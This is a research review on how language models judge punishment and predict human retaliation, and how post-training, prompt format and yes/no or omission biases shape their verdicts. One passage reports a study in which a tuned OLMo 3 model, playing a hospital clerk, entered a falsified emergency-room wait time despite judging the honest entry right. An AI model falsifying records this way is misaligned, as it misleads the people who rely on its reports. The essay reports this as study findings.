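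This result suggests that reasoning doesn't calm a model down. The evidence from the punishment game is less clear, since asking about feelings had the largest effect on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is a reasoning model. Asking a model how it feels is a different intervention from making it angry, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they don't support a general rule either.

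Tak and colleagues compared the direction of these shifts with published human research and did not collect new human ratings. Their experiment therefore shows what can make a model harsher, but it doesn't measure how harsh the model is compared with people. They warn that someone could exploit the effect to get more punitive recommendations without changing the evidence. The director of Dana's charity might accidentally get a harsher recommendation by describing the theft in a rage.

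Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether a defendant's statement changes the verdict by having 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants' statements and the profiles of 12 jurors with different political views, and a practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. Each juror decided each case with and without the statement, choosing either "not guilty" or the most serious charge that applied. An expert had scored the charges for severity on a scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

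Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. When they changed, the statement often backfired. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models, as in three of these four:

| | Milder after statement | Harsher after statement | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | +0.11 |
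| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | +0.59 |

The average changes are small on a 15-point scale. They may also reflect the evidence in the statement rather than harshness, because a statement that pleads for sympathy can admit the act. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without the statement and convicted him with it, citing "his own admission". Comparing the statement with a neutral summary of the same facts would have shown how much the pleading itself contributed.

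Still, the result contrasts usefully with the leniency that many tuned models show toward users on AITA. Here, the model judges someone other than the user, and including that person's side doesn't reliably make the verdict more favorable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar pattern on AITA, where narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong received slightly more blame.

Wu finds several similarities between the model jurors and human ones. In one human experiment, 66% to 75% of jurors kept their first opinion, which is close to the models' figures. But models could change their opinions as often as people do and still convict far more or less often. The models also gave harsher verdicts when they played conservative jurors, which is consistent with studies of real juries. Since the profiles state each juror's political leaning, the models may be acting out what they have learned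 about conservatives, which is not evidence of how severely they would judge without a profile.

### Convicting people whom courts acquitted

The strongest signs of harshness come from models that predict verdicts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean criminal courts, including acquittals. They gave models the facts from each judgment and asked for a verdict. They prompted the models to consider in turn whether the act met the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it.

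They also tested a version in which the model first plays a judge, then a defence lawyer who looks for reasonable doubt, and then the judge again. The table shows both kinds of error for three small open models:

| | Acquitted defendants convicted | With defence lawyer | Guilty defendants acquitted | With defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |
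| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |

Without the lawyer, Qwen and Gemma convicted nearly everyone. Two commercial models also leaned toward guilt. GPT-4.1 mini convicted 60% of the defendants who had been acquitted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash convicted 77%. Llama, by contrast, was more likely to acquit a guilty defendant than to convict an acquitted one, and adding the lawyer made it convict more.

Jeong and Lee blame the way courts describe the facts. The descriptions follow the prosecution's account even when the court acquits, and models see such texts both in training and in the test. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, which would require giving the models neutral summaries of the same cases. It would also help to have people judge the original descriptions, because anyone who reads only that a man struck a stranger without provocation will probably convict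 him. Without a human sample, the error rates don't show that the models are harsher than people, only that they disagree with courts that had more information.

The prompt also made a large difference, moving the same model from very lenient to fairly harsh on the same cases. Researchers tested Qwen on a set of Chinese cases, some of which they had rewritten to make the defendant innocent. With a plain prompt, Qwen acquitted 70% of the guilty and convicted 30% of the innocent. When the prompt included the three steps and a list of the elements of the crime, it acquitted only 4% of the guilty and convicted 53% of the innocent.

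Models may be harsh here and lenient on AITA partly because they accept whatever account the prompt contains. The accused writes the story on AITA, while the prosecution supplies it in the Korean judgments. If so, a model has no fixed tendency toward mercy or severity, and its verdict on Dana would depend on whether she or the charity's lawyer described the theft. The evidence from AITA is mixed, though, since removing the narrator's voice did not simply shift blame onto the narrator.

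### Is any of this retributivism?

The Princeton students were harsher when sentencing for deterrence than for desert, so a harsh model isn't necessarily retributive. To tell whether it is, we need to know which features of a case change its sentences.

The punishment game comes closest to revealing retributive motives, because it removes most of the practical reasons to punish. The observer never meets the same players again, so punishing can't improve how they behave later in the game. It doesn't make the outcome more equal either, since punishment after a split of 16 to 14 leaves the players with 0 and 14. An observer who pays to punish may well think that the player with 16 deserves it.

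But retributivism also requires punishment to be proportionate, and the models' behaviour wasn't. They punished a player who proposed 16 to 14, taking one point more than his fair share, about as often as one who proposed 20 to 10, taking five more. Observers couldn't choose a smaller punishment, but they could let small wrongs pass, and people did so more often than the models. Someone who cared about proportion would hesitate to take 16 points from a player for keeping one too many. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a rule that unfairness calls for punishment and applied it with little adjustment for the circumstances. That seems a better description than retributivism.

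In the game, R1's reasoning used relatively more words about emotion, while people's explanations used more words about fairness. These word counts can't show which consideration determined the choice.

In a separate test, Tak and colleagues found that models rated more harmful acts as more wrong and more deserving of punishment. As with people, this pattern is consistent with both deterrence and desert as reasons for punishing. The researchers did not vary how well a punishment would deter, so the result does not distinguish between them.

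A retributivist would regard the result of the anger experiment as a mistake, since the judge's existing anger about something else doesn't make the car salesman deserve more punishment. The result may look like evidence of retribution because people often associate anger with revenge.

In experiments with people, Carlsmith and colleagues varied the seriousness of a crime separately from the deterrent value of punishing it. None of the experiments described here does this with models, and none makes a model choose between desert, deterrence and rehabilitation.

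To suit models, such a test would need new vignettes, because a model may have seen the published ones in training and could repeat the known human result. It would also need more than two levels of seriousness. A model that treats every wrong above some threshold alike would give the same sentence for two wrongs above it, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that seriousness never affects its sentences.

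Rehren and Zisman's method, in which people request facts about a case one at a time, would also work. A model could ask how much Dana stole, whether she is likely to steal again or how widely newspapers will report her sentence. Researchers would repeat the test many times with the list in a different order, and the fact the model requested first most often would show which purpose of punishment it puts first.

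Researchers could then compare the model's stated reasons with the sentences it recommends. If it gives eighteen months as the sentence Dana deserves, but recommends five years after being told that such thefts are hard to detect, the extra time is for deterrence, even if the stated reason is desert.

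## Does post-training make models worse at predicting human retaliation?

Suppose Dana offers to repay the charity in instalments if it doesn't go to the police. The director is furious and may refuse, even though a prosecution would recover less of the money. Predicting whether the director will refuse is different from judging whether refusing is right, so a model could predict the refusal correctly and still advise against it.

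Post-training could therefore make a model's advice more forgiving without affecting its predictions. But training a model to give answers people approve of might also lead it to predict behavior people approve of. If Dana's lawyer asked such a model how the director would react, its answer might understate the risk of prosecution.

### 120 pairs of models

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base and tuned models predict people's choices in games. It used 120 pairs from 23 model families, each pairing a base model with a tuned model from the same developer. The tuned models had typically been through both SFT and preference fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

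The people had played four kinds of game:

- Bargaining: two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which can lose value each round.
- Persuasion: over 20 rounds, a seller who may lie about a product's quality tries to get a buyer to purchase it.
- Negotiation: a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to deal with someone else.
- Repeated matrix games: 195 people played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

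The participants played against language models. Those in the matrix games knew their opponent might be one, while in the other games the opponent had a human name.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the game so far, and recorded the probabilities it gave to words such as "accept" and "reject" as the next word. If "accept" had a probability of 60%, "reject" 20% and all other words 20%, the predicted chance of acceptance was 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 75%. They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and people's actual decisions, coded as 1 for accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 for refusing or defecting. The model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

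| | Human decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Base models predicted better than post-trained models in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. They still weren't very accurate, since even the best correlations were only about 0.5. Their median lead in bargaining was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest, but in the matrix games it was only 0.04 and 0.11.

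The paper puts the probability of such a lopsided result arising by chance at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, several models appear in more than one pair, and every pair predicted the same human decisions. The direction of the result is more convincing than that probability, because base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

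### Filters and controls

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, and two filters removed about half of them. The first excluded a pair if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability on average, because the prediction then rested on words the model was unlikely to produce. The second excluded a pair if both correlations were below 0.3, because it means little for one poor predictor to outperform another.

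The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also tested on AITA posts, had these results:

| | Probability on decision words (base, tuned) | Correlation (base, tuned) | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 97%, 100% | 0.34, −0.10 | Yes |
| Persuasion | 91%, 50% | 0.35, 0.15 | No, tuned model below 80% |
| Negotiation | 84%, 92% | 0.17, −0.19 | No, both below 0.3 |
| Repeated matrix games | 99%, 100% | 0.39, −0.08 | Yes |

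The base model did better in all four rows, but only two of them count. Base models also did better in 380 of the 480 comparisons (3.8 to 1) without either filter, so the result doesn't depend on the filters, although they make it look stronger.

Base models received the games as plain text and tuned models in their usual chat format. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received the same plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's chat format, which the base models had never trained on. So the difference in format can explain only part of the gap.

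Another objection is that the standard prompt put the model in the player's position, so a tuned model might have answered with what the player should do instead of predicting what the player would do. Shapira and colleagues tried 14 wordings, one of which asked the model to predict what a participant had decided. Base models beat tuned models in 105 of 108 comparisons with that wording. They also won 98 of 102 when the prompt described a player who valued fairness, and 100 of 106 when it described a selfish one.

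Across the ten usable wordings, base models beat tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The other four wordings produced too few valid pairs, mostly because base models rarely continued with a decision word unless the prompt had a rigid format. These tests covered only bargaining and negotiation, so asking explicitly for a prediction might still help tuned models in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Where tuned models predicted better

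Tuned models did better when there was no history of play. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 2,416 matrix games that people played only once and 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. They also split three of the original games by round.

| | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
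| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

Tuned models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. Among the first-round results, only their lead in bargaining is too large to attribute to chance. Still, given the results in the table, tuning is unlikely to have simply damaged the models' general ability to predict people.

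Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning gives models a "normative bias". Raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so a tuned model predicts behavior that people approve of. This bias improves predictions when people follow the norm and worsens them when people bluff, retaliate or hold an opponent's past moves against them.

The one-shot games support this reading less than they seem to. In these games, the correlation with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, was 0.62 for people's choices, 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions. But the equilibrium reflects self-interest, which people don't necessarily approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, while raters who like cooperative answers would presumably prefer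 cooperation. Tuned models may therefore be predicting textbook play rather than the moves people approve of. Shapira and colleagues mention textbook answers as a possible contributor, but they didn't measure which moves people approve of.

The one-shot figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The paper reports that 71 pairs passed a filter requiring at least one correlation of 0.3, but its appendix lists correlations near zero for both kinds of model on these games, with none above 0.16.

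A simpler explanation is that tuned models are better at using the payoffs in a prompt. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), Herr, Acero and colleagues had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game. The base model's choices depended mainly on which option the prompt listed first. The tuned model's choices depended about equally on that order and on the players' goals as described in the prompt. A base model like this would have little to base its answer on in a one-shot game, but it could continue the pattern in a transcript of earlier rounds.

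The lottery results are consistent with this. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with people's choices rose from 0.19 to 0.67 after tuning, as if the base model had barely used the odds. Qwen2 72B's correlation was already 0.81 before tuning and fell to 0.72 afterward.

### Is retaliation the reason?

None of the paper's analyses isolates retaliation. They divide the results by round, stakes, wording and other settings, but not by the opponent's previous move or the size of the offer. The link to punishment is therefore an inference from the finding that base models predict better once a game has a history, and retaliation is one of several ways people respond to history.

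The closest evidence is a round-by-round breakdown of predictions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In rounds 1 to 3, tuned models won 20 comparisons and base models won 12, a difference that could be chance. Base models won 93 to 23 in rounds 4 to 7 and 92 to 27 in rounds 8 to 10. Either retaliation or habit could produce this pattern. A player who has cooperated five times will probably cooperate again, and a base model could predict that just by continuing the sequence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether base models beat a rule that always predicts the player will repeat their last move.

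Habit can't explain the bargaining results in the same way, because an acceptance ends the game and everyone still playing has only ever refused. But a player may refuse just to get a better offer. A buyer who stops trusting a dishonest seller may only be cautious, and a player who defects against a defector avoids another loss as well as getting even. The clearest case of retaliation would be refusing a low final offer, since both players then get nothing. People may also refuse an insulting first offer out of anger, yet first-round bargaining is where tuned models predicted better.

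Even a breakdown by the opponent's last move would need a different measure, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. Suppose people defect 80% of the time after an opponent defects and 20% of the time after an opponent cooperates. A model that predicts 80% and 20% is exactly right. A model that predicts 11% and 10% misses nearly all the retaliation, but its correlation with people's choices is the same. A more direct measure is:

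retaliation effect = chance of defecting after a defection − chance of defecting after cooperation

In this example, the effect is 60 points for people, 60 for the first model and 1 for the second. Researchers could calculate this effect for people, base models and tuned models from the existing Prisoner's Dilemma data. A smaller effect in tuned models than in base models or people would be good evidence that tuning leads models to underestimate retaliation.

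We also can't assume that raters disapprove of retaliation. Many people admire someone who stands up to a cheat, and the tuned models in Liu and colleagues' game paid to punish unfair splits more often than people did.

### What models advise and do

Earlier work examined what models recommend. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), Chan, Riché and Clifton collected scenarios in which someone has broken an agreement or harmed another person, and a second person must choose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment. In one, Bob becomes a knight by promising to obey Alice, the ruler of a small kingdom, and soon breaks one of her rules.

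Crowdworkers wrote some of the scenarios, and text-davinci-002, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote 400 more. Contractors accepted 294 of those 400. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 20, they found that the contractors had misjudged six. In half of these mistakes, they had wrongly called a punishment lenient.

In a forced choice, larger instruction-tuned GPT-3 models gave more probability to the proportionate punishment. That probability changed little with size in GPT-3 models without instruction tuning, so Chan and colleagues conclude that the tuning plays a crucial role. But comparing trends gives weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after tuning, and a flat trend could mean consistently harsh, lenient or mixed choices.

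A model can choose the proportionate option without being retributivist. Chan and colleagues give a deterrence argument for proportionality, in which a lenient penalty may not discourage the offender and a harsh one does needless harm. They also varied whether the two people would deal with each other again. This should matter to anyone who punishes to deter, but it did not significantly change the models' choices.

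In conversation, a later version, text-davinci-003, was more lenient. It recommended the lenient punishment over the proportionate one in seven of nine conversations (three for each of three scenarios). The sample is tiny, but the contrast resembles van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that models blame AITA narrators less in free replies than when they must pick a verdict.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how models themselves respond to defection. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1.5% after its opponent defected, a retaliation effect of about 71 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Both are tuned models, so post-training doesn't always remove retaliation from a model's own play. However, a model that retaliates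 may still be poor at predicting human retaliation.

An overall cooperation rate is much less informative. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that the tuned Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner, compared with 56.1% of the time for people. Qwen's partner also cooperated in every round, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen would forgive a defection.

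## Why is a difference between a base model and its tuned version hard to interpret?

Suppose a base model recommends prison for Dana in a theft case in 60% of its answers and the tuned version does so in 35%. Post-training may have made the model more lenient, but three other explanations could account for the 25-point difference even if the model's severity toward theft hasn't changed. The base model's answers may not have depended on the facts of the case, the two models may have received the question in different formats, or the tuned model may be more likely to answer "no" to any question. Researchers have to rule out each of these separately.

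### When the base model hardly judges

In Yang and colleagues' AITA tests, the base models gave nearly every post the same label, which is easy to spot. Readers are more likely to misinterpret a base model whose answers vary only slightly with the case.

Wu and Shi (2026) encountered this problem in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a study of how models judge motives. In their main scenario, a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and, depending on the version, tells nobody, the compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives on a scale from 1 to 6, with three statements each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

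The human ratings came from 867 people in two earlier experiments. The main model was Google's tuned Gemma 4 12B. It answered as 200 simulated respondents per version, whose ages and genders matched those of the human sample.

When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also rated his intent to harm lower. Its rating for duty was about the same as people's when he told the compliance office, but 1.36 points higher when he told the newspaper. Nine other tuned models, including four recent Claude models, also rated concern for others higher and intent to harm lower than people did.

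To find the source of these differences, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one feature in a model's internal activity. They described each of 70 everyday events in four versions, each stating a different motive, and trained one probe per motive. They then put the probe's output and the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite.

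| | Told compliance office: probe | Told compliance office: rating | Told authorities: probe | Told authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings roughly match the probe readings for the two malicious motives, so Gemma doesn't seem to detect malice and then leave it out of its answer. The ratings for duty and concern are far above the readings, so the extra duty and concern appear only when the model answers.

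The probes could detect malice. The reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. A sentence that only gave him a grudge raised both the reading and the rating by 0.2 or slightly more.

Like Tak and colleagues, Wu and Shi also altered the model's internal activity directly. They took the difference between the model's average activity on texts stating a malicious motive and on texts stating the opposite. Adding about 90% of that difference, for either malicious motive, brought both malicious ratings to roughly the human level. The rating for duty barely moved until they had shifted the activity by more than 80% of the corresponding difference, and then it fell steeply. When it matched the human level, the rating for concern was 0.81 points too low, so no single shift reproduced the human ratings.

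Free-text answers suggest that Gemma attributes less malice than people do, but they give less support to the idea that it attributes more virtue. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explained his behaviour by a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, while Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the story included a grudge, Gemma gave this explanation 55% to 93% of the time. But when the employee reported to the company or the regulator, Gemma mentioned duty in only 35% of answers, compared with 72% to 74% for people. These figures are also sensitive to irrelevant details. Adding a sentence about an armchair raised Gemma's 35% to 72% in one version of the story and lowered it to 9% in another.

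### A scale five times narrower

All of those results describe a tuned model. To see what post-training contributed, Wu and Shi planned in advance to compare the gap between probe and rating with the same gap in Gemma's base model. They ran the comparison but concluded it was uninformative because the base model used so little of the rating scale.

Across the 70 events, the tuned model rated texts that stated a motive 2.32 to 2.71 points higher than texts that stated its opposite. The base model rated them only 0.45 to 0.50 points higher. The tuned model's scale was therefore roughly five times as wide, based on the middle of each range (2.5 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 5.3).

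If both models separate two whistleblowers by 40% of the distance between the two sets of texts, the tuned model's ratings of them will differ by 0.4 × 2.5, or 1 point, and the base model's by 0.4 × 0.475, or 0.19 points. Someone who compared the raw ratings would conclude that tuning had made the model much more sensitive to motives, although it had only spread the ratings out.

Compression could also create a false finding about retributivism. The Princeton students punished graver wrongs about 1.3 points more severely than lesser ones. If the base model's answers were compressed by the same factor, that difference would shrink to a quarter of a point, which a small study could miss. The base model would then seem to ignore the seriousness of a crime, and tuning would seem to have made its punishments proportionate.

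Dividing each model's ratings by the width of its own scale corrects for this, but it also magnifies the errors. An error of 0.1 points is 4% of the tuned model's scale and 21% of the base model's, so the correction works only when the base model's scale is wide enough. Wu and Shi had set a minimum width of 0.3 points, which the base model met, but the comparison was still too imprecise to use.

A quick check beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The base model clearly separated "Dr Bauer is a physician" (5.48) from "Dr Bauer is a fish" (2.30). It also separated a malicious Dr Bauer from a protective one almost as well as the tuned model did (1.03 points versus 1.05). That check used a single simulated respondent, and the compression showed only across the 70 events. A study of punishment would need a similar range of clear cases, from honest accidents to planned violence,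 before researchers could trust the base model's ratings of a case like Dana's.

The base model also received a different prompt, with four example ratings from an unrelated survey instead of an instruction to answer with a single number. One was a 2 for a statement that attributed an annoying motive to a neighbour, which might teach a model to rate bad motives low.

Post-training probably didn't remove a representation of Dr Bauer as malicious, since the probe for intent to harm gave readings no higher in the base model than in the tuned one. This evidence is weak because the probe passed the researchers' checks in only two of the base model's layers.

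Even a successful comparison would have revealed little about leniency toward offenders, because the offender in the story is Dr Schmitt and none of the 12 statements is about him. The tuned Gemma model was more generous than people toward someone who did the right thing. But when Dr Bauer knew about the fraud and stayed silent, which was arguably wrong, the model gave him less credit than people did, by 0.37 points for duty and 0.85 for concern.

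### Plain text and chat format

A tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while a base model usually gets plain text. Giving both models the same plain text removes this difference, but it may change how the tuned model behaves.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), for example, tested whether models act against their own moral judgment, using 248 scenarios in which breaking a rule would be convenient. In one, a hospital gets a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, and a clerk whose job depends on the bonus has to record a wait of 38 minutes. The model plays the clerk and chooses what to enter, and in a separate call it says which choice would be right. The tuned OLMo 3 consistently judged the honest entry to be right, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

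In the scenarios that passed the study's screening, OLMo acted against its own judgment about one time in five. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure, which shows that the pressure had an effect.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested the models with a raw frame, a plain text that stops just before the letter of the chosen option. This works for base models too, since it needs only the probabilities of the letters. The study averaged the results over eight orders of the options and required the letters together to have at least half of the total probability.

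In scenarios with nothing at stake, removing the chat template reversed the direction of the difference between acting and judging in the tuned OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, though not in Meta's tuned Llama 3.1. For OLMo and Tülu, comparing the base and tuned models in plain text therefore isn't neutral, even with identical prompts, because the tuned model doesn't behave as it would in a chat.

Testing both models in both formats solves much of this. Here are made-up rates of lenient verdicts:

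| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 44% |
| Tuned model | 46% | 66% |

The usual comparison, between the base model in plain text and the tuned model in chat, gives a difference of 26 points. With the format held constant, the difference is 6 points in plain text and 22 in chat. The 22 points are closer to what a user would notice, and the 6 points show how little of the change carries over to text that doesn't look like a conversation, so neither figure is the "true" effect of training. A study that reported only one could make the same training look powerful or trivial. Shapira and colleagues ran both same-format comparisons in their study of games, and their main result held, but nobody seems to have done the same for verdicts about punishment.

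### Inaction and the word "no"

The lenient answer to "Should the charity report Dana to the police?" is "no", but a model could also give that answer because it favors inaction or the word "no". If post-training strengthened either of those preferences, the tuned model would look more lenient than the base model even if its view of theft hadn't changed.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found both preferences in tuned models. People tend to judge harm from acting more severely than the same harm from not acting, which is called omission bias. The models in the study (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and two versions of GPT-4) showed this bias more strongly than a representative sample of 285 Americans.

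A preference for inaction can look like altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as staying in a useful job when staying was framed as a decision to act, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. A study that used only questions where the altruistic option was to do nothing would have found the models almost perfectly altruistic.

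The preference for "no" appeared when the researchers asked about an action and then about its opposite. In dilemmas adapted from AITA, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases and that the other two did not. Something about training a model to be a chatbot apparently produces these biases. The Centaur result strengthens this conclusion because it shows that fine-tuning as such doesn't produce them.

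The comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the biases, because a base model that answered at random would also show no bias. It would say "yes" and "no" equally often to every wording. The test covers only one model family. Meta's chat version had gone through both SFT and preference fine-tuning, so either stage could be responsible. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot applications.

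Rewording the question separates leniency from the two biases. Suppose that in one version of Dana's case nobody has contacted the police. In the other, the charity's complaint will reach them tomorrow unless the director withdraws it. Each version allows two opposite questions, and the table shows how three simple models would answer:

| | Lenient model | Model that prefers inaction | Model that prefers "no" |
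|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint yet: should the director file one? | No | No | No |
| No complaint yet: should the director refrain from filing one? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complaint pending: should the director withdraw it? | Yes | No | No |
| Complaint pending: should the director leave it in place? | No | Yes | No |

All three models spare Dana on the first question, which is the one most people would think to ask. The lenient model also spares her on the other three questions, but the other two models have her prosecuted on two of them.

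Real models mix these tendencies, and the same four questions can measure how much of each a model has. For example, a model might spare Dana in 85%, 65%, 35% and 55% of its answers to the four questions, in the order of the table.

- leniency = average of all four = 60%
- pull toward inaction = (85 + 65 − 35 − 55) ÷ 4 = 15 points
- pull toward "no" = (85 + 55 − 65 − 35) ÷ 4 = 10 points

The first question alone would have put the model's leniency at 85%, but 25 of those points come from the two biases. This calculation assumes that the effects are additive, which may not be true near 0% or 100%, where there's little room for a bias to appear.

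*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this method on a larger scale, to 218 dilemmas. One involves a deer that the reader has hit with a car. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if asked. In the other, the friend is about to do it and will stop only if told to. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers can't reflect a consistent view about whether the deer should be put down.

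Eight tuned models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it wasn't especially consistent, since it answered "yes" to both in 23% of cases. "Yes" always means acting in this test, so two "no" answers could come from either a bias toward saying "no" or a bias toward inaction.

The rates also depend on the choice of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept those on which a model gave conflicting answers when it answered as a follower of each of five moral philosophies. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all their valid dilemmas. The bias may therefore affect answers about Dana's sentence, on which reasonable people disagree, more than answers about whether she did wrong.

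More recent models don't necessarily lean toward "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas. The study varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action and which answer came first. A further test replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. These variations separate a bias toward a word or position from a bias toward affirming whatever the question proposes.

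On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking leaned toward "no" by 0.91. The word itself accounted for 0.70 and its position on the page for 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, at −0.08, but leaned toward affirming the proposal by 0.42 when it answered with letters. A bias against the word "yes" could explain the difference by cancelling the bias toward affirming on the yes-or-no questions.

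Such a bias can look harsh or lenient depending on the wording of the question, as with OLMo's constant "no" to political questions. Its direction also varies between models, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

Huang also avoided the problem by letting models state their decision in their own words and having another model classify it. In 97.5% of the replies, two judge models from different companies both found a clear decision. The decisions agreed well with separate ratings of each option (median correlation 0.87). However, a base model might not state a decision at all.

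### Several changes at once

When researchers compare a released base model with a released chat model, they measure the combined effect of everything the company did in between.

The effect of post-training can differ even between models built from the same base, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, Meta's version acted against its own moral judgment, while Tülu showed no detectable tendency to do so. The apparent effect of post-training on Llama 3.1 therefore depends on which tuned version is compared with the base model. The scenarios did not concern punishment, but there is no reason to expect verdicts on punishment to vary less between tuned versions.

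In OLMo 3's checkpoints, the gap between judgment and action was already present after SFT, and DPO didn't enlarge it. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the probability of the rule-breaking action, but the increase was no longer clear once the study accounted for the model's greater overall confidence.

That adjustment matters for any study that records probabilities. Suppose a checkpoint gives the lenient answer a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and further training squares the odds of every answer. The new odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The probability of leniency rises by 9 points only because the training makes whichever answer was already more probable even more so. If the lenient answer had started at 40%, the same training would have lowered it to 31%. A real shift toward leniency would raise the probability in both cases.

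To fully isolate the effect of one stage, researchers have to train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. Bhatia and colleagues did this by training the same base models on different datasets. Researchers can afford to do this with small models, but the results may not hold for the largest ones.

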